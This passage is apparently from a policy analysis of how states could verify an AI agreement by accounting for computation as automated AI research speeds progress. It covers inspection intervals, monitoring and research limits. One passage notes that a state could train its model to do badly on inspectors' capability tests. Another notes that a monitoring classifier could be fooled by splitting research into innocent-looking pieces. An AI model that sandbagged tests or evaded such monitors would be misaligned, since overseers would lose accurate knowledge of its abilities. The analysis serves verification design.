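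Frontier models have grown, so realistic experiments may have to grow too. In a second version, they therefore counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford instead of raw computation. The cost of such experiments had risen faster than salaries. The estimate of σ was now −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more AI researchers without more experiments would add nothing.

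Neither number deserves much weight. There were only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation. Based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company used a third as much computation on research as on training every year. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much computation on experiments that year as on final training runs. The assumption especially weakens the second version because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, when that number is one of the things the model is supposed to explain. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

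Spending also suggests how much more research additional researchers would produce. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending, written as a fraction, equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1 per cent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If this relationship held over larger increases, doubling the number of researchers would produce only about 26 per cent more research. In the middle case in Whitfill and Wu's model, where σ is exactly one, r would then have to exceed 3 for progress to keep accelerating, and most published estimates are well below that.

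The estimates of r may also be too high, because many of them include only staff as research input. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, faster than staff numbers. If experiments on those chips produced much of the past progress, each unit of research effort achieved less than the estimates imply. Tadepalli's paper leaves experiments out of its model, so its result in favour of acceleration doesn't address this objection.

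Compute accounting works better if experiments are the bottleneck. Experiments that train a model use chip-hours and leave weights and checkpoints behind, so inspectors can count them more easily than ideas. An agreement that held experiments at a fixed level would then also slow g. In the extreme case where σ is zero and r is 1.2, holding experiments at their starting level would make C fall about 3.6-fold in the first year and 1.8-fold in the second. Without the bottleneck, C would fall 18-fold in the first year. In the quarter starting a year later, N would be about 1.2, compared with 9.7 in the table, which is a large improvement but still too high to rule out a secret generation.

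How much research a state could hide depends on how large its experiments have to be. Whitfill and Wu discuss a developer who can draw conclusions about frontier models from runs a thousand times smaller. In the running example, each run would take 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the unexplained remainder would cover about 310 such runs each quarter. The state could do that research in secret, but would have less computation left for a secret model. If even smaller experiments are enough, limiting them would require far more accurate accounts.

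Giving AI researchers more chips may also produce smaller gains than growth models predict. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to AI development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive, with more loss and repetition as developers add agents and compute. Growth models usually account for part of this effect by assuming that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, but they estimate the amount of duplication from human laboratories. Thousands of copies of one AI model may duplicate more work than people do, because they start with the same knowledge and tendencies.

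### Evidence from 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that people define "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways (METR 2026). A company can truthfully report that AI helps to build its next model even if progress is not accelerating, so an inspecting state needs to know specifically whether C is falling faster than before.

Anthropic reported in September that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. It divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had taken each one over. It published only the overall shares, as Tadepalli notes, so outsiders can't check which tasks counted or how they scored.

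Even if the figure is right, it implies less acceleration than it seems to. In Tadepalli's model, the remaining human tasks put a ceiling on the speed-up. If AI could do 26 per cent of the tasks with unlimited computation, research could go at most

(1 − 0.26)^(−2.56) ≈ 2.2

times as fast. The exponent depends on how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another, and plausible values put the ceiling anywhere from 1.4 to 5.9. The real gain would be below the ceiling because computation is limited. Besides, leading a task under human supervision is not the same as doing it alone.

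OpenAI's figures show a similar dependence on people. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully still needed human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI also said that the share of its research computation going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, which means the share started at 1 per cent or less. The 100-fold growth and the $600 a day measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, but not how much they discover.

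Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of the quality of research decisions made by its staff and its models. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Company reports also suggest that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems.

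This unevenness could make efficiency gains speed up briefly and then slow down. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that each use half of the computation, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if that part needed no computation at all, C would only halve, and N in the example would rise from 0.31 to 0.62. Some improvements are also limited by the hardware, since software that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential can at most double its efficiency.

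Progress might also be limited to work that a computer can easily check, such as mathematics and programming. C would then depend heavily on how inspectors define a generation. If they measured it with mathematics and programming tests, C could fall sharply, even though building models that were better at everything else would take as much compute as before.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to combine such evidence into a single test. They asked how much research effort must rise, for each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index, for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The condition is

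return to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

A coefficient of 6.5 means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to a model's score. The return to research is set at one because efficiency and research effort are both assumed to triple each year. Each additional point then has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

They estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so this works out at about 9 per cent a point. They concluded that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be strengthening. They also think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. A broader METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

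The conclusion is sensitive to two of the assumptions behind it. If the whole fourfold gain came with the latest eight points, the rate would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. If efficiency improves tenfold a year while research effort only triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent. The result of the engineers' survey would then exceed the threshold, but the result of METR's would not. However, the growth in OpenAI's use of agents suggests that research effort is now more than tripling, which would raise the threshold.

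Tadepalli, writing six weeks later, is more open to an explosion. The two conditions for one both held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations, which drew each uncertain quantity from a range of published values. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, because the ranges come from noisy and mostly historical data. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

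On this evidence, an inspecting state shouldn't assume that g has already exploded, but it also shouldn't use past rates to predict g over the next few years. Past rates are a poor guide because the reported use of AI in research has changed too much in 2026 alone, and the data economists used to estimate r come mostly from laboratories where people did nearly all the thinking.

### What inspectors could measure

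An inspecting state would like to know how much of the other side's computation goes into AI research. To find out, it would have to measure experiments, inference by AI researchers, and everything else separately. Outsiders can't do this even for American companies. Cunningham and colleagues found some estimates of computation for experiments but no data on how much inference companies use for research. They ask companies to publish both figures.

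Public disclosure would give inspectors a starting point. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that American companies disclose how far they have automated their research, including what AI can do on specific research tasks. They oppose making this compulsory, although they favour legislation on risk management and incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Such reports go to a company's own government, and a rival government would have to decide whether to believe them. Fist and colleagues treat verification between parties that distrust each other as a separate problem that still needs new technology.

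Experiments are the easier part to verify. If the agreement requires a record of every training run, inspectors can add up the computation used by runs that didn't lead to a released model, without having to understand the idea behind each one. A state could label an experiment as a failed product, but the total would stay the same because both belong to research and development.

Inference is harder because physical measurements of the computation don't show its purpose. Network taps could show where requests come from and how much text the models produce. An agent that starts training jobs might also leave a recognisable pattern of a burst of inference, a small training run, then more inference, which inspectors could find without reading the text. But a state could send the agent's requests through an ordinary commercial service, or have a person start the jobs an hour later.

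A better method might be to classify the work automatically. The isolated cluster that re-runs sampled answers already has access to their text, so it could also run a classifier that both states had approved and release only the share of computation labelled as AI research. The sampling would be accurate enough, since if the true share were 5 per cent, a random sample of 1,000 equal slices of computation would usually give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of it.

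The classifier's mistakes would matter more. If it wrongly labelled 3 per cent of ordinary work as AI research, a state that did no AI research would appear to spend 3 per cent of its inference on it, which is more than the thousand heavily assisted researchers would use. Such errors could arise because software for a weather model can look very much like software for a language model. A state could also hide AI research by breaking a problem into innocent-looking pieces or describing it as a mathematics exercise. The classifier would therefore need testing against people trying to fool it, as the detectors of hidden training did.

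Even if inspectors knew the correct share of computation used for automated research, they could infer little about g, because one per cent used to run a very good AI researcher could lower C more than 10 per cent used to run a poor one. Inspectors would also need to know how good the models are at research, and they could test this without seeing any of the state's own work. The model that does declared research is a declared model, so a copy is already available in the isolated cluster. Inspectors could give it a standard problem, such as training a small model to a fixed score with as little computation as possible, and record how much computation it saves. If they repeated the test with each new declared model, a sudden improvement would warn them that g might be about to rise.

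Cunningham and colleagues caution that benchmark questions differ from real training problems, and a state could train its model to do badly on the test. A poor result would therefore give the inspecting state no reason to assume a lower g, but a good result would still be informative, because a model can't show an ability it lacks.

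## Setting inspection intervals and tightening limits

An inspecting state that can't measure g still has to decide how often to look at the accounts. Three delays affect how soon it can stop a secret training run:

- *Recording delay* is the time between a chip doing some work and an instrument registering it.
- *Reading delay* is the time until inspectors examine the record.
- *Response delay* is the time between a suspicious reading and an action that stops the run.

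Inspectors can stop a run before it finishes only if the delays in recording data, reading it and responding to it add up to less than the length of the run. Recording is usually quick. A power meter can take several readings a second, although a chip in Shavit's scheme saves a piece of a model only about once every ten days. Reading can also be quick if instruments report remotely or inspectors live on site, but the speed of the response depends on governments.

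The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has unusually short deadlines. A state accused of a violation has to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, an Executive Council can call for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the state has to open the site within 24 hours. Even if the council decided immediately, about six days would pass before inspectors got in. The five-day limit is half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and Scher and colleagues think it may still be too long. The council also has to agree by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites.

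Suppose the state in the running example stops hiding and puts all one million chips on a forbidden run. At first, the run takes about two weeks. If C falls tenfold over the next year, the same chips could do the required computation in a day and a half. A real run would take longer because training steps have to run in sequence, but the state could still finish before inspectors had permission to enter, even if a continuously recording meter revealed the run on the first morning.

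### The longest interval that keeps N below one

For a state that does hide its work, the formula for a falling C gives the longest interval after which N is still no more than one. Setting N to one and solving for T gives

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × C₀ / r)

Here r is again the unexplained computation per year, not the return to research. In the example, r / C₀ is about 1.26 a year if each interval is exactly 90 days. The last column of the table assumes that the state's chip stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent global rate, and that inspectors still leave five per cent unexplained.

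| Yearly fall in C | Longest interval at the start | Longest interval a year later | A year later, with a growing chip stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 289 days | 289 days | 77 days |
| 3 times | 208 days | 85 days | 27 days |
| 6 times | 180 days | 43 days | 14 days |
| 10 times | 165 days | 27 days | 8 days |
| 60 times | 129 days | 5 days | 1.4 days |

At first, quarterly visits are frequent enough at every rate in the table. A year later, they are frequent enough only if the rate is zero and the chip stock is not growing. An agreement that fixed a 90-day interval at signing would therefore look sound for several months and then fail, even if inspectors worked the same way throughout.

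Underestimating g would lead inspectors to visit too rarely. If they believed C was falling threefold a year, they might set an 85-day interval for the second year. If the true rate was tenfold, the state would have enough unexplained computation for up to 3.9 generations between visits. Hidden chips also make shorter intervals necessary. At the tenfold rate, a concealed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cut the starting interval from 165 days to 75.

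These intervals still have to include the three delays. If a response takes 30 days, an 85-day limit leaves 55 days between readings, a 43-day limit leaves 13, and a 27-day limit leaves none.

The formula also starts from zero after each visit, but a clean visit doesn't rule out an unfinished run. In the example, the running total reaches one after 208 days at the threefold rate, however many times inspectors have visited. More frequent visits help if inspectors use them to explain part of the remainder or to find a piece of the secret model, but they don't extend the 208 days if they produce only another five per cent remainder.

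### When the accounts lose resolution

Shorter intervals can't compensate indefinitely for imprecise measurement. With a standard error of 1 per cent, the smallest diversion that inspectors could reliably detect in one quarter was about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Once C falls below that figure, a state could divert enough computation for a generation and still have more than a 5 per cent chance of avoiding an alarm.

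That happens after about 17 months if C falls threefold a year, 11 months if sixfold, 8 months if tenfold and 5 months if sixtyfold. If the chip stock also grows 3.3-fold a year, these times shorten to about 8, 6, 5 and 4 months, because 1 per cent of a larger total is a larger error. The chance of detection falls gradually. At the tenfold rate with a constant chip stock, a diverted generation has an even chance of going unnoticed only after about a year.

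Monthly accounts would restore some of the lost resolution, but only if the errors are random. If each month's total has an independent uncertainty of 1 per cent, the errors partly cancel over a quarter, and the detection limit for the quarter drops from 1.0 × 10^26 to about 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. At the tenfold rate, this postpones the loss of resolution by roughly three months. Systematic errors wouldn't cancel, so the quarterly limit would stay the same.

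Making the accounts more accurate would help more than making them more frequent, but the required accuracy soon becomes extreme. After a year at the tenfold rate, inspectors would have to leave no more than about 1.2 per cent of the computation unexplained to keep N at one with 90-day intervals. After two years, the limit would be 0.12 per cent. In the example, the allowance for measurement error alone is 3.3 per cent.

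### Fixed and unannounced visits

Inspectors can also vary the timing of their visits. Game theorists have studied this with *inspection games*, mathematical models in which one player decides when to inspect and the other decides when to cheat. Each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Suppose a visit catches a secret run only if the run is under way at the time. If inspectors come every 90 days, a state can begin a 60-day run the day after they leave and finish about a month before they return. If inspectors instead hold a private lottery each morning, with a 1 in 90 chance of a visit that day, they still come once every 90 days on average, but the state never knows whether it has time to finish.

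| Length of the secret run | Caught by a visit every 90 days | Caught by the daily lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Never, if timed well | 28% |
| 60 days | Never, if timed well | 49% |
| 120 days | Always | 74% |
| 180 days | Always | 87% |

Fixed visits work better against long runs, and random, unannounced visits work better against short ones. Short runs become more useful as C falls, so an inspecting state should rely more on random visits over time. It could also keep the quarterly visits and add the lottery, which would roughly double the number of visits.

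Whether a given chance of being caught deters the state depends on what it stands to gain and lose. If getting caught stops the run, the state has reason to cheat when

(1 − c) × gain > c × loss

where c is the chance of being caught. With the 49 per cent from the table, the loss has to be slightly larger than the gain to deter cheating. But if inspectors discover the run only after it ends, the state keeps the model and still suffers the penalty. The loss then has to be more than twice the gain at the same c.

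A limit on the number of visits creates another weakness. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. After the twentieth, the state would know that no more could come until the count restarted. Inspectors would therefore have to keep some visits in reserve, even if they had several plausible leads early in the year.

The 24-hour notice period also gives a state time to stop a run and remove a few drives. To make this harder, officials could watch the site during those 24 hours and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would protect the evidence at a site inspectors already suspect, but it wouldn't help them choose the right site.

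### Continuous monitoring and its intelligence cost

Inspectors stationed permanently at a site have almost no reading delay. Scher and colleagues propose continuous checks of all chip use at declared sites, using resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements from outside the chips and repeated sampling of the declared work. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. The United States also keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

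People may be needed on site for some time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip security that can withstand a state secretly trying to break it. New chips would then take more time to reach data centres, although Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where they were. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of researchers from both countries, also report that some verification methods are more mature than others and call for further testing with public authorities and industry.

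The strongest objection is the risk of espionage. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on the test-ban negotiations, Daley (2026) argues that each additional measure of assurance can expose something valuable. An inspector checking how chips are connected and how busy they are could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computation, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support the military or intelligence services, and how a leading company organises its training.

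Daley illustrates the difficulty with a comparison between missile silos and fermenters, made by the arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may see valuable trade secrets. A data centre is as easy to spot as a silo, but its contents are as hard to interpret as a fermenter's.

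Better analysis makes both detection and spying easier. A series of compute totals meant to reveal only whether a state complied may also show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite pictures and data on hiring and electricity use. The inspecting state can store the totals and analyse them years later with better AI, so a government deciding what to disclose has to guess what future systems could infer from it.

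Daley proposes "filterability" as an answer. Inspectors would receive evidence of compliance through a channel that separates it from other secrets, and the inspected state could check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He says that whether this can work against a rival state is conjecture. Scher and colleagues suggest less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, but concede that different rules for different sites might look unfair.

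Closer monitoring does little to reduce response delay unless someone can act on what it finds. A resident inspector with authority to cut the power could stop an open violation in minutes, while one who had to send a report to the capital would mainly document it.

### Switching off chips that inspectors can't verify

Chips without power contribute nothing to R, so Scher and colleagues would require states to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors can't verify well enough, and to let inspectors confirm continuously that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the only measure that remains reliable when other checks leave doubt, because an operator can cut the power to all the chips in one building from a single point.

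If inspectors always leave five per cent of the compute unexplained, switching off half of the chips halves r. In the second year, at the tenfold rate, this extends the longest interval from 27 days to 49. To allow a 90-day interval, the state would have to switch off about three-quarters of its chips. It would do better to start with the chips that inspectors understand least, such as those exempt from sampling, since these account for a disproportionate share of the unexplained compute.

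A shutdown also stops permitted work. A hospital or a weather service may depend on the same chips, and a state would probably shut down commercial chips while keeping its military ones running. Hidden chips are unaffected, so they make up a larger share of what the state could still use as declared chips are shut down.

Scher and colleagues considered going further by destroying the chips and the means to make them. A state that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would make a slow response much less dangerous. They decided against this because they think monitoring can preserve the benefits of existing AI. They also mention a middle course, a mutual kill switch that would let either country permanently disable the other's chips. This would make the response almost immediate, but it would also let a rival damage a country's economy during an unrelated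 crisis.

### Lowering the permitted size of training runs

An agreement could also lower its limit on training computation as methods improve. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed treaty limits ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. One proposal would have countries meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the limit, while other researchers thought revisions might be needed every couple of months.

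If C, the computation needed for a given capability, falls tenfold a year and the limit is revised annually, C will fall to a tenth of its earlier level before the limit changes. If the limit is revised every two months, then between meetings a run of unchanged size becomes equivalent to one about 47 per cent larger. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the agreement's technical body change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and any council member could veto it.

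Lowering the limit restricts the state further but doesn't help inspectors detect violations. The accounts would still leave the same amount of compute unexplained, and more forbidden runs could fit within that amount because each could be smaller.

Lower limits would also affect more people. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. They calculate that 16 H100s working efficiently could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years for 10^24. If the same capability came to need a tenth of the computation, the two-year run would take 73 days. Scher and colleagues consider reducing the permitted group to eight chips, but oppose monitoring ordinary computers even if that became technically necessary.

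### Limits on research

The remedies so far reduce r, shorten a delay or change the rules, but none slows the fall in C. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The restrictions in their draft cover research on distributed training methods and more efficient chips, since both would make undeclared work easier to hide.

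Besides the gradual fall in C, Koopmanschap and Barten worry about sudden drops. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, and a different approach to AI might need so little that accounting for chips would become pointless. If limits on research slowed the fall in C from tenfold to threefold a year, the longest interval in the second year would rise from 27 days to 85 without more inspectors. But they leave open how much such limits would slow progress, so the threefold figure is only an illustration.

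The two countries would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking their job changes and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, which is a manageable number to track, but millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more would be limited to methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique in such a run would suggest forbidden research.

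They acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. In the United States it might also be unconstitutional. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats information about making nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment someone creates it, even privately. The courts never settled whether the law violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, which wanted to publish an account of the hydrogen bomb. Algorithms have many more legitimate uses than bomb designs, so secrecy would be harder to defend in court.

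The checks also depend on people doing the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing AI systems didn't obviously seem capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence. They argued that if models could substantially automate AI development, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training. The companies' 2026 figures make it doubtful that people will do the research. An inspector can interview a researcher about a suspicious change of job, but there would be no job change to ask about if a state gave the work to copies of a declared model.

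### The precedent of Iran's centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers shows why states might accept limits on research. American officials said that it would keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, compared with two or three months before. Ignoring any uranium already enriched, that time is roughly

time = enrichment work needed for one bomb / (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each)

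The deal limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years. With the same number of centrifuges, each five times as productive, Iran could have done a year's enrichment in about ten weeks. So the negotiators also restricted which advanced centrifuges Iran could test with uranium, and in what numbers, for roughly a decade.

The same reasoning applies to compute accounting, because better algorithms get more capability from each chip, just as better centrifuges do more work per machine. To keep warning time fixed, a negotiator in either field has to limit these improvements or keep reducing the number of machines.

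The comparison fails in several ways. A better algorithm can run immediately on chips a state already has, whereas a better centrifuge is of little use until someone builds and installs hundreds, and inspectors can watch the workshops. The material needed for a bomb is a fairly stable physical quantity, but C depends on how the parties define a generation. Iran accepted limits on its own programme in exchange for sanctions relief, while the United States and China would both have to restrict an industry they see as central to their economies.

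Enforcement would differ too. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on Iran, and the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025, as precedents for acting against a dangerous programme. Both would be less practical between two nuclear powers with large economies. The Iran deal began to break down when the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran later installed more advanced centrifuges, and no new restriction could remove what its engineers had learned. A state that left an AI agreement would likewise keep its improved methods.

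### Moving computation away from research

A milder approach would discourage research without banning it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean controlling when AI systems above a chosen capability level appear, in one country or internationally.

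Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded with a conditional plan in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published by the Institute for Progress. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move computation and staff to other work, which could include inference for users, new applications and research that makes further automation safer.

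This would sacrifice less than switching the chips off, because people would still benefit from them. It could also slow the fall in C, particularly if experiments are the bottleneck in research. But the plan is for American policy, and rival states would find it harder to verify, because a state could use the extra inference to run AI researchers.

Fist and colleagues are unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages, especially if governments carry it out badly. They worry that it could slow the spread of useful AI, penalise cautious companies, and create a regulator that later helps a few firms gain power. They therefore focus on preparations that would be worth making even if automated research turned out to be less dangerous than people fear.

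### Warning instead of a limit

An article from the National Institute for Public Policy rejects limits altogether, arguing that governments make a category error when they treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology in which countries compete through chips, factories, skilled people and energy. This criticism doesn't rule out compute accounting, which counts one of those inputs, but it does explain why a limit would be expensive. Unlike a cap on warheads, a cap on computation would affect every industry that uses it.

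Daley considers a weaker agreement in which the two countries could both continue developing AI, but would have to declare any training run above an agreed size before starting it and allow the other side to monitor it. This would give each country some protection from surprise. A large undeclared run would still violate the agreement, but a state that wanted a more capable model could train one openly.

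The required interval would then depend on how quickly the other country could react. If it needed 60 days to strengthen its defences or start a comparable project, inspectors would have to warn it at least 60 days before the new model became useful. They could tolerate an N above one if the extra models didn't give an advantage within that time. A falling C would still be a problem, because a dangerous run could become too small to require declaration.

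Daley's bargain also depends on neither side expecting a short lead to become permanent. If a few months' advantage could bring lasting dominance, the leader would have little reason to agree, because warning would help the country behind and remove the leader's advantage of surprise. Automated research makes this condition harder to meet. A state that believed its next model could greatly speed up research might value even a short period of secrecy more than a reliable warning from its rival.
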